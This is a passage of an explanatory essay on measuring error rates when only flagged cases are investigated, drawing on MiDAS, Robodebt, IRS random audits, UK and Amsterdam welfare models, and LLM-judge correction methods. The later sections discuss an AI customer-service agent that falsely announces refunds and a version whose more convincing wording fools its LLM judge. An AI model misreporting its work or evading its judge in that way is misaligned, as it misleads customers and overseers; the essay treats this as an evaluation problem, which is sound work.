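The lower rate in the second row suggests that human involvement helped. This is plausible because, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), staff in these cases had been in contact with the claimant, who could supply what the database lacked. But the agency did not choose at random which cases went to an investigator, so those cases may have been stronger from the start. The court also noted that staff could apply the same decision rules as the computer.

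An investigator could do little when the necessary record was missing. MiDAS often had an employer's wage total for a three-month quarter but not for each week. It spread the total evenly, so a person who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost the job appeared to earn $500 in each of the 13 weeks. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), released partway through the review, reported that this averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals among cases with some staff involvement. New information from the claimant accounted for 15%. In another 7.5%, the agency had information on file that had arrived after the decision.

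The reviewers reversed the averaged cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. The agency had first treated missing figures as grounds for an accusation, but now dropped the accusation when they were missing. A reversal therefore means only that the agency could not support its accusation, not that the claimant had been entitled to the money. In most reversals in the wider review, the agency concluded that people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud.

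### Australia averaged a year's income

Australia's Robodebt scheme used the same shortcut on a larger scale. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held figures for the year. Services Australia, which pays the benefits, acknowledges that when it could not explain a difference between the two, it calculated debts by averaging the tax office's figures. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people between 2015 and 2019.

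Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports an income of zero in each of those 13 fortnights. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, which makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 every time she reported.

The annual figure in this example is correct, but it doesn't show when she earned the money. A woman who had worked all year at half the pay would have the same total. Mahran's lemma applies because no one can tell the two women apart from the total alone, whatever calculation they use. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme harshly criticized the method in its July 2023 report. In the report's preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

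Before Robodebt, the agency had a better way to fill the gap. The Commission explains, in a passage of its report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, that compliance officers used to talk to recipients, examine their files and use legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, the agency could act on tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. It gave recipients an income figure and left them to disprove it. If they did not, it raised a debt automatically.

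So the agency could have obtained many of the missing records, at some cost per case. To save that money, it passed the work to people who might no longer have their payslips, and treated those who didn't do it as agreeing with the debt.

### Appeals as a way to supply the missing record

The accused person often knows where the missing record is, and an appeal lets them bring it to someone who can change the decision. In Michigan, some claimants showed judges documents they had already sent to the agency but MiDAS had not considered. The Talent Investment Agency said that hearings often bring out facts nobody had given the agency before. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions on all kinds of claims.

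But few of the people MiDAS accused appealed. The agency resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period through appeals, about 7% of the total. In the other 62,784, the claimant never appealed. When the agency reviewed those cases, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. By the agency's own later standard, an official who took the lack of an appeal as an admission of fraud would usually have been wrong.

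Many people never appealed because they did not know they had been accused. The court found that many learned of the decision only after the 30-day deadline for appeals. The notices didn't mention that claimants could appeal late if they had a good reason. Kristen Mendyk had moved, and said she never received the letters sent to her old address. MiDAS took $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds, and she said she learned of the fraud findings only when she tried to claim again in 2017. She accepted that she should have updated her address and that she had mistakenly reported the wrong wages.

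Even people who heard in time could find it hard to appeal. MiDAS reopened claims from as far back as 2007, and few people keep proof of what they earned in a particular week for that long. In one dispute over benefits, a hearing supervisor had to send the case back because the agency could not reproduce its decision from the old computer system. Hearings also took time to arrange. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that more than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were waiting for a judge in April 2015. According to the court's earlier opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the claimants alleged that the agency had ignored many people's written attempts to appeal.

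Lawsuits brought some compensation much later. According to Bridge Michigan, a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement for people falsely accused by MiDAS, fifteen months after the state agreed to it in October 2022. According to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the court ruled against other claimants and in favour of the agency's supervisors, because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

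An appeals system would work better if the evaluator confirmed that the notice had arrived, stated which record was missing, and gave the person a chance to supply it before collecting any money. Even then, appeals would correct only wrongful accusations. Claimants whose fraud MiDAS missed had no reason to object, and neither does an attacker when a security agent closes an alert about the attack.

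## What does an error rate mean when only some cases are ever investigated?

A benefits office that investigates only the claims its system flags doesn't find out which of the others were fraudulent, just as a company rarely learns which of the security alerts it dismissed were attacks. Any error rate the office calculates from its own files covers only the investigated claims, and the rate for all claims may be very different.

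Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. A label is the true answer for one case, such as "fraudulent" or "honest". *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) describes the problem using a decision D, which is 1 if it reveals the true answer Y* and 0 if it doesn't. In a benefits office, D is the decision to investigate. If a model predicts t(X) from the recorded facts X, the office wants to know P(Y* ≠ t(X)), the share of all claims that the model gets wrong. Its files give only P(Y* ≠ t(X) | D = 1), the share the model gets wrong among investigated claims. More investigations of the same kind make that figure more precise, but it still covers only investigated claims.

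Medical researchers faced this problem much earlier. Doctors usually take a biopsy only after an abnormal scan, so they know little about the cancers that scans miss. Begg and Greenes published a correction for this "verification bias" in 1983.

The problem also affects anyone who wants to test an AI system before trusting it with decisions. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the test data come from the decision process the new system is supposed to improve.

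### Which errors stay hidden

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are fraudulent, and a model flags 500 claims.

| | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 9,300 |

If the agency investigates every flagged claim and no others, it learns only the top row. It can correctly report a precision of 60%, but it doesn't know about the 200 frauds in the bottom row. Every fraud in its files is one that the model flagged, so the model appears to catch them all. The agency could also be misled about whether a change is an improvement. A stricter model that flagged only the 100 most blatant claims might be right about 90 of them. Precision would rise to 90%, but the model would miss 410 frauds instead of 200.

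A card issuer with the same numbers learns only the figures in the bottom row. Customers dispute the 200 fraudulent payments that went through, so the issuer knows how much fraud its model misses. But a blocked payment never takes place, so the issuer can't confirm that 200 of its 500 blocks stopped honest customers.

The card issuer may make this worse if it treats its blocks as proven frauds. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, simulated this with more than 500,000 real applications to open an account at a large bank. Each month they trained a new model on data that labelled as fraud every application earlier models had flagged. They set the models to flag 5% of honest applicants, the limit banks usually require. By the last of four rounds, the model appeared to meet that limit when the researchers checked it against the labels the bank would have.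 Against the true labels, it was flagging 30% of honest applicants in the older age group, up from 8% in the first round. Setting a separate threshold for each age group, a common way to equalise error rates, didn't stop the gap between the groups from widening, because the thresholds relied on the same false labels.

The remedy is to investigate a random sample of cases. The benefits agency could investigate 950 of its 9,500 unflagged claims, or one in ten. It should find about 20 frauds, which implies about 200 among all the unflagged claims. If it finds exactly 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 130 to 310 missed frauds. That puts the model's recall between 49% and 70%, which is a wide range but well below the 100% implied by the agency's own files.

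For the card issuer, a random audit means letting a few flagged payments through to see whether they are fraudulent. In this example 60% of them would be, and the issuer would bear the loss.

### Correcting for who was checked

Begg and Greenes' correction does the same scaling for each test result separately. Let n₁ be the number of flagged cases and p₁ the share of *investigated* flagged cases that turn out to be positive, and let n₀ and p₀ be the same figures for unflagged cases. Then

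recall = p₁n₁ / (p₁n₁ + p₀n₀).

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 patients have a scan. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy and 5 have cancer. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But only 10% of patients with a normal scan had a biopsy, compared with 75% of those with an abnormal scan. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the recall is about 57%. The same scaling raises the share of healthy patients who had a normal scan from 58% to 91%.

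The estimate depends heavily on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected recall would be 87%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% because doctors had found no missed cases among the women they examined. One such case would have reduced it to 70%.

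The correction also assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, the choice of whom to biopsy has nothing to do with who has cancer. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random". A random audit guarantees it by selecting cases by chance, which doctors and fraud investigators usually don't do.

### When investigators know more than the file shows

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims that contain inconsistencies, investigates them all, and finds that 100, or 10%, are fraudulent. It also receives 1,000 consistent claims, of which only 20 are fraudulent, and investigates these only if someone phones in a tip. Tips arrive for 18 of the fraudulent claims and 10 of the honest ones, so 64% of the 28 consistent claims that the office investigates are fraudulent.

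If nobody records the tip-offs, a model trained on these investigations will learn that tidy claims are more suspicious than inconsistent ones, when the opposite is true. The Begg-Greenes approach doesn't correct this, because it assumes that the 28 investigated claims are typical of all 1,000 tidy ones. It therefore estimates about 640 frauds where there are 20.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer found signs of this in heart medicine (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026). Doctors use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to help decide who needs an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. They also consider symptoms and blood tests, which a model given only the ECG doesn't have. A patient with a normal ECG is likely to have the examination only if something else worries the doctor.

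The researchers trained three models on patients who had the examination, to predict whether doctors would reopen or bypass a blocked artery. Among such patients, the models had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77. Among patients who had no further tests, the models' scores had an AUROC of 0.38 to 0.48 for predicting a major cardiac event within 30 days, which is worse than guessing. The two results aren't directly comparable, because nobody knows which of the untested patients had blocked arteries, and cardiac events are an imperfect substitute. But a separate experiment fits the explanation. A model trained to detect unstable angina, a condition that often leaves no mark on an ECG, ranked untested patients almost backwards. In the tenth of patients with the lowest scores, 34% had a cardiac event, compared with 6% in the tenth with the highest. Models trained on types of heart attack that show more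 clearly on an ECG still had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71.

In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues tried to correct the reversed ranking by giving more weight to tested patients whose ECGs made testing unlikely. The ranking stayed reversed until they calculated the weights from everything that had influenced the decision to test, including facts the model couldn't see. The benefits office could do something similar if it recorded every tip-off and also investigated a random sample of tidy claims without one. Recording the tip-offs alone wouldn't be enough, because the office has never investigated a tidy claim without one.

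### What random tax audits revealed

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns at random and others because it suspects a problem. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds with the agency's help, using 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014 and all 791,900 audits from 2014 that the IRS had chosen on suspicion.

In the random audits, the share of people who understated their tax by more than $200 rose fairly steadily with income, and the average understatement was largest in the top tenth of incomes. But after 2010, people with incomes of roughly $6,700 to $26,000 were more likely to face one of the authority's ordinary audits than people in any higher income group. Many of these audits were cheap checks by post before the authority paid a refund.

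The ordinary audits alone could not have revealed this mismatch. An authority that audits many low earners will find many low earners who made mistakes, and a model trained on those findings will recommend auditing more low earners.

Black and colleagues cite earlier research that found that random audits miss some evasion by people with high incomes, so the real mismatch may be larger. Examiners also check nearly every line of a return in a random audit, but only particular issues in an ordinary one.

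Black and colleagues then used the random audits to test different ways of choosing whom to audit. More flexible models that predicted *whether* someone had misreported were more accurate, but moved audits from high earners towards middle earners. Models that predicted *how much* someone owed moved audits towards high earners and raised more money. When the researchers chose audits to maximise the return on their cost, nearly all of them fell on people with lower incomes. Random audits gave the authority a fair test of each rule, but it still had to decide which goal the rule should serve.

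### Audits that recover money and measure the whole population

About 15,000 random audits a year take up examiners' time and fall on many people who have done nothing wrong. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tried to make one set of audits serve both purposes. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. A model predicts how much money an audit of each return would recover.
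2. The method can reserve some audits for the returns with the highest predictions.
3. It sorts the returns into groups by predicted amount. A setting controls how strongly it favours the high-risk groups.
4. For each remaining audit, it draws a group at random, with better odds for riskier groups, and then draws a return at random from within that group.
5. After the audits, it weights each result by one divided by the return's chance of selection. A return with one chance in ten counts ten times, and a return with one chance in a thousand counts a thousand times.

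The weighting in the last step, known as the Horvitz-Thompson method, gives the right answer on average even though the audits concentrate on suspicious returns. This requires that every return had some chance of selection and that the authority knows what that chance was.

Henderson and colleagues tested several methods on random audits from 2006 to 2014. Each method could select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and then estimated the average understatement across the full set. In the table, bias is the error that remains after averaging over 20 repetitions, and spread is the standard deviation between repetitions. The last column combines the two into a typical error for a single estimate.

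| How the method chose returns | Money recovered | Bias | Spread | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 19% |
| Mostly highest predictions, some at random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 31% |
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 15% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling recovered more than three times as much as random audits, with almost no bias. But its individual estimates were the least reliable of the four methods, because a few rarely chosen returns with very large weights can change the result substantially. A setting that gave up $1 million over the whole period reduced the spread to 24.5%.

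The second row has the smallest typical error. It used a model's predictions for unaudited returns, and the model could reuse what it learned in earlier years. Henderson and colleagues still consider such estimates unacceptable for many public purposes, because nothing guarantees that the bias is small. The tax authority could check the bias here only because it already had random audits for comparison. Averaging over several years would also reduce the errors of Adaptive Bin Sampling, but it would not remove a bias that runs in the same direction every year.

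### The control group for Universal Credit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) describes a model that scores these requests for fraud risk. An official reviews each high-risk request and decides whether to pay. The department also sends officials a random sample of requests that the model scored as low-risk. It doesn't tell them the risk score or that a model referred the case.

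This design is good because the low-risk sample can reveal frauds that the model misses, and officials who don't know why a case reached them can't be harsher on cases the model flagged.

The department found that high-risk requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in its random control sample, which it says combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". It presumably sampled the same fraction of each group, or reweighted the results, so that the sample represents requests in general. If half the sample were high-risk instead, with no reweighting, the sample's fraud rate would be at least half the high-risk rate, and the ratio could not be more than 2.

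In that case the 2.9 doesn't show how much fraud the model catches. Recall, the share of fraud caught, equals the ratio multiplied by the share of all requests that the model flags. In the 10,000-claim example, the ratio is 60% divided by 5%, or 12, and the model flags 5% of claims, so it catches 60% of the fraud. A model with a ratio of 2.9 would catch about 15% of the fraud if it flagged 5% of requests, and 58% if it flagged 20%. In its December 2025 entry in the government's register of algorithms, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department withholds how often officials use the tool, so outsiders can't do this calculation.

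It is also unclear how much of this is fraud. The department counts a flag as correct if the official refuses to pay the advance. An official might refuse because the claimant didn't send a document in time, and the claimant can apply again and may still receive Universal Credit itself. The control group reduces this problem because the same standard applies to both groups, but it doesn't solve it. If officials wrongly suspect the same kinds of claims that the model flags, they will confirm its mistakes. According to the December entry, the department trained the model on the outcomes of past advances, so it may have learned from officials to flag those claims.

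The department also compared how the model treated different groups in 2024–25. In the table, a value of 1 means that a group had the same likelihood as its comparison group.

| Claimants | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that an official refuses a flagged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
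| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 or over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but officials were much less likely to agree with its flags on the older claimants. This suggests that the model flags older people too often. The figures for the oldest group are extreme but come from only 0.1% of the data.

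The finding on nationality is harder to interpret. Officials refused flagged requests from UK and non-UK nationals at about the same rate. If the model simply flagged non-UK nationals too readily, one would expect officials to refuse a smaller share of their flagged requests. But equal refusal rates could also result from officials having the same bias as the model. Either way, non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to have a request flagged and then approved. The finding might be easier to interpret if the department published what officials found in the random sample of low-risk requests from each group.

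The department concluded that discrimination was a minimal concern but said it would retrain the model. It noted that claimants whose flagged requests were approved typically waited one extra day for their money.

*Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), by the National Audit Office, the United Kingdom's public spending watchdog, reports that the model is flagging too many older claimants and non-UK nationals. It estimates that the model has saved £4.4 million since May 2022.

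The same review shows how a random sample can change the way a success rate is interpreted. In a much larger programme, the department reviews existing Universal Credit claims that it has targeted for checking, and in 2024–25 it found that 20% of them were incorrect. In the random sample that the department uses for its annual fraud statistics, 24% of claims were incorrect, which raises doubts about how well the programme targets claims. The department replies that the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, whereas the programme looks for larger ones. That may well explain the difference, but the department would have to apply the same threshold to both to find out.

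### Amsterdam's pilot without a control group

In 2023, Amsterdam tested a model called Smart Check for deciding which welfare applications needed investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the model used 15 pieces of data about each applicant. An employee checked every flagged application before a full investigation began.

The city had trained the model on past investigations. More than half of the applications in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists using results the city supplied. In practice, staff had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many people unless someone adjusts its threshold.

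In an early test that did not affect applicants, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data, and most of the difference disappeared. But during the pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others.

Lighthouse Reports and the city disagree about whether the model was otherwise an improvement. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations, and that these were barely more likely to uncover a problem than under the old method. The city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better, with fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The pilot couldn't settle the matter because the model had completely replaced the old method, so the two never ran at the same time. If the city had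 assigned applications to one or the other at random, it could have compared them directly.

The pilot also gave little evidence of what the model missed. Staff could still send an unflagged application for investigation if something about it worried them, so the known misses were the ones staff had noticed. The alderman responsible stopped the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination.

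### What an agency can work out without random audits

An agency without random audits can still calculate limits on how much fraud its model misses. In the example of 10,000 claims, it has found 300 frauds among the 500 flagged claims and knows nothing about the other 9,500. The total number of frauds could be anything from 300 to 9,800, so the model catches between 3% and 100% of them. Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data narrow the answer only to a range. Without added assumptions, more cases of the same kind won't narrow it further.

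Comparing rules can be more informative. Suppose the agency flagged 100 claims from people who had recently moved house, and only 5 were fraudulent. A rule that stopped flagging these claims would miss 5 more frauds but wrongly accuse 95 fewer people. It would make 90 fewer errors however many of the unflagged claims were fraudulent, because both rules treat those claims the same way.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) develop a general method for such comparisons. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each of two groups of people, and fairness by how far the groups differ in the share who receive a given decision. An evaluator can calculate that difference without knowing any true answers. The method tests whether an existing rule could be among the best available for *some* possible set of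 missing answers. If it couldn't, the method constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing answers are. This would help a regulator decide whether an agency could have used a less discriminatory rule. The paper is preliminary, and applications to real data are still in progress.

Differences between investigators can also narrow the range. Suppose an office assigns claims to caseworkers at random. A lenient caseworker investigates 10% of their claims and finds fraud in 3% of all their claims. A strict colleague investigates 40% and finds fraud in 4.5% of all theirs. Because both receive the same mix of claims, at least 4.5% of the lenient caseworker's claims must be fraudulent too, so they are missing at least a third of the fraud. The strict caseworker's results also lower the upper limit on the fraud rate, from the 93% implied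 by the lenient caseworker's results to 64.5%. Lakkaraju and colleagues used similar differences between judges to compare an algorithm's recommendations on bail with the judges' own decisions.

Chen and colleagues worked out the tightest limits this kind of evidence allows and the condition under which it gives an exact answer. Roughly, unrecorded facts that affect the chance of fraud must be unrelated to how much caseworkers differ in how they treat a claim. A tip-off would usually break this condition, because fraud is more likely when there is one and even a lenient caseworker would follow it up. Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong to rely on.

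Liu and colleagues' method gives exact answers if the missing answers are missing at random, given the recorded facts, and if every kind of case has some chance of being investigated. An agency that investigates only flagged claims fails the second requirement, because unflagged claims have no chance of being investigated. A random audit of unflagged claims would meet both requirements.

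## How many look-ups are needed, and how far can cheaper judgments replace them?

A random audit requires one look-up per audited case. Suppose a supervisor at the airline can ask the card processor whether particular refunds went out, and the processor charges for each answer. The supervisor has to decide how many answers to buy and whether an LLM judge's much cheaper verdicts can replace some of them.

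### What a clean sample shows

If a share p of the agent's refund announcements is false, the probability that n random look-ups find no false ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is about 3/n. So 300 clean look-ups support the claim that fewer than 1% of announcements are false, because at a rate of 1% or more, a sample of that size would contain at least one false announcement about 95% of the time.

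The table gives the approximate number of look-ups the supervisor needs, depending on how many errors turn up.

| Claim | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% are false | 60 | 95 | 125 |
| Under 1% are false | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| Under 0.1% are false | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |

Auditors use the same arithmetic. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, gives the example of an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate in some control, such as a required approval. The auditor may accept that the rate is below 5% if a sample of 60 items shows no failures, but not if it shows two or more. The total number of items hardly matters unless it is very small, so 300 look-ups with no failures support the same claim about ten thousand announcements as about ten million.

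A good system can easily fail such a test. If 0.5% of the agent's announcements are false, the chance of 300 clean look-ups is only 22%. The supervisor can't solve this by drawing fresh batches of 300 until one is clean, because a bad system would eventually pass too.

Claims about separate groups of customers need many more look-ups. If 5% of customers write in Spanish, a random 300 will include about 15 of them, and 15 clean look-ups show only that the error rate for Spanish speakers is below 18%. To support a claim of "under 1%" for each of ten groups, the supervisor needs 3,000 clean look-ups, or 300 per group. Each of the ten bounds would still have a 5% chance of being wrong, so being 95% confident in all ten at once takes about 530 clean look-ups per group.

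Measuring an error rate takes more look-ups than showing that it is low. In Advani's customer-service runs, about 7% of apparent successes were false. The supervisor needs about 2,500 look-ups to measure a rate like that to within one percentage point, and four times as many to halve that margin.

Sometimes the processor will have no answer. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version of the international standard, an auditor who can't check an item in any suitable way must count it as an error. Auditors may substitute another item only if the check doesn't apply, as with a properly cancelled cheque. If 6 of the supervisor's 300 look-ups return no answer and the rest are clean, counting those 6 as errors raises the upper bound from 1% to about 4%. Unlike MiDAS, the supervisor uses missing answers only to make the estimate of the agent's reliability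 more cautious, not to accuse anyone.

The supervisor also has to sample from the right list. Checking the refunds the agent announced will never reveal one that it owed a passenger and forgot. The PCAOB standard gives a similar example of unrecorded sales, which an auditor can find by starting from shipping documents. The airline could start from cancelled bookings.

### Choosing cases by value and risk

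A false announcement about a $5,000 refund matters more than one about $100. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors examine every item they judge too important to leave to sampling, for instance because a single error could exceed the total error they can tolerate, and they sample from the rest. They can also divide the rest into groups of similar items and sample from each, which reduces the number of checks they need. IAASA gives the examples of grouping by monetary value and by the age of unpaid bills. A result applies only to the group it came from, so the auditor has to combine the groups' results to draw a conclusion about the total.

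Suppose the agent announced 100 refunds of $5,000 and 9,900 refunds of $100. The supervisor looks up all the large ones and finds 6 false, and looks up a random sample of 300 small ones and finds 3 false. Under the tax audits' weighting, each of those 3 counts 33 times (9,900/300).

| | Looked up | False | Estimated false in total | Estimated money missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 refunds | 100 of 100 | 6 | 6 | $30,000 |
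| $100 refunds | 300 of 9,900 | 3 | 99 | $9,900 |
| All | 400 of 10,000 | 9 | 105 | $39,900 |

About 1% of the announcements are false, although dividing the 9 errors by the 400 look-ups would give more than 2%. False announcements account for 2.7% of the total value. The supervisor should report the 1% figure if the concern is misled passengers, or the 2.7% figure if it is missing money.

Auditors can also use monetary unit sampling, which samples dollars instead of refunds and so makes a $5,000 refund 50 times as likely to be selected as a $100 one. If 300 randomly chosen dollars all belong to refunds that were paid in full, at most about 1% of the $1.49 million is missing, or $14,900. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), published jointly by GAO, the US federal audit office, and the government's inspectors general, calls the uncertainty that remains after a clean sample "basic precision".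 The method is a poor way to find out how many passengers were misled, because it rarely selects small refunds.

An evaluator may already have made some look-ups that were not random. In *A note on efficient audit sample selection*, Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden (2021) describe a way to reuse them. A program chooses which new cases to add and which old ones to drop, so that within each group of similar cases the selection no longer depends on the original, possibly mistaken, classification. For the airline, that classification would be the judge's verdict. Like the Begg-Greenes correction, the method assumes that nothing else connects the selection with the truth, so it would not suit look-ups prompted by passengers' complaints.

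### Correcting many judgments with a few true answers

An LLM judge can grade every announcement, but its pass rate may be far from the true rate. Prediction-powered inference uses a few look-ups to estimate the judge's bias and then subtracts it. Let s be 1 if the record shows that an output is correct and 0 if not, and let s̃ be 1 if the judge passes it and 0 if not. The judge grades N outputs, and the evaluator looks up another n at random, which the judge also grades. As Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) set out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, the estimated share of correct outputs is then

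θ̂ = (average of s̃ over the N outputs) + (average of s − s̃ over the n look-ups).

Suppose the judge passes 92% of 10,000 outputs. It also passes 92% of the 200 that the supervisor looks up, but only 84% of those 200 are correct according to the records. The corrected estimate is 0.92 + (0.84 − 0.92) = 0.84, or 84%.

The 200 look-ups alone would also have given 84%. The judge adds precision because it can show whether the 200 were typical. If they had by chance been easier than average, with the judge passing 94% of them and the records confirming 86%, the correction would have brought the estimate down to 84%.

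How much precision it adds depends on how often the judge is wrong. The variance of the estimate is

Var(s̃)/N + Var(s − s̃)/n.

With 10,000 judged outputs, the first term is tiny. The second term is smallest when the judge nearly always agrees with the records, or is nearly always wrong in the same direction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula in terms of the judge's two error rates.

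If the judge's only mistakes in the sample were 16 false outputs that it passed, the corrected estimate has a 95% margin of ±3.8 percentage points. The look-ups alone would give ±5.1, and the supervisor would need about 360 of them to reach ±3.8. But the same pass rates could arise if the judge passed 26 false outputs and rejected 10 correct ones. The corrected estimate's margin would then be ±5.8, wider than the margin from the look-ups alone.

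To prevent this, Dorner and colleagues describe a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the look-ups alone. The best weight on the corrected estimate is

λ = Cov(s, s̃) / ((1 + n/N) Var(s̃)).

λ is about 0.9 for the better judge. For the worse judge, λ is about 0.2 and the margin is ±5.0, so that judge contributes almost nothing.

The method needs random selection and accurate labels, but not an unbiased judge, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). Trying to remove a known bias without any true answers is riskier. LLM judges tend to favour long answers, for example, but longer answers are sometimes better. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), correcting for length on one set of ranked answers reduced the share of the two best answers that were found from 58% to 52%.

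### Why a correction may not carry over to a new agent

After paying for 200 look-ups, the supervisor may want to reuse the correction when the airline updates its agent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes an estimator that allows this under an assumption about how the judge makes mistakes. It uses the judge's pass rate p, the share of correct outputs that it passes, q₁, and the share of false outputs that it rejects, q₀:

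θ̂ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The better judge above passed all the correct outputs and rejected half of the false ones, so the estimate is (0.92 + 0.5 − 1)/0.5 = 84%, as before. The estimator remains valid for a new agent if the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an output is correct, not on which agent wrote it.

Suppose the new agent is also right 84% of the time, but words its false announcements more convincingly, so the judge rejects only a quarter of them. The judge's pass rate rises to 96%. With the old error rates, the formula gives (0.96 + 0.5 − 1)/0.5 = 92%, so the agent appears to have improved by eight points although only its wording has changed.

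*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a failure of this kind with two language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On biology questions, the judges were much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other. One judge's value of q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5. Applying one model's correction to both produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The supervisor therefore needs some fresh look-ups for every new agent, if only to check that the old correction still works.

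### Why a judge rarely saves more than half of the look-ups

Even an ideal correction is only as useful as the judge behind it. Dorner and colleagues measure the benefit by a factor τ. If τ is 1.8, then 200 look-ups with the judge are worth 360 without it. They prove that no unbiased estimator can do better than

τ = 1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. This limit holds however many outputs the judge grades.

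Their main theorem concerns judges that are no more accurate than the system they evaluate. Let b be the share of the system's outputs that are correct, and a the share of the judge's verdicts that match the truth. If 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² is at most one half, so τ is at most 2 and the judge can save at most half of the look-ups. The theorem assumes that outputs and verdicts are either right or wrong, that the evaluator selects look-ups uniformly at random, and that the estimator is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes.

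An example shows why the limit is so low. Suppose 900 of 1,000 announcements are true, and the judge is right about 900 of the 1,000. It then makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are false announcements. If it catches 50 of the false ones and misses the other 50, it must wrongly reject 50 true ones, and τ is only 1.25. In the best case, it catches all 100 false ones and wrongly rejects 100 true ones, so τ is 1.8.

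A high rate of agreement with the records is a poor sign that a judge is useful. When 90% of announcements are true, a program that passes 90% of them at random agrees with the records 82% of the time and has no bias on average, but it saves no look-ups.

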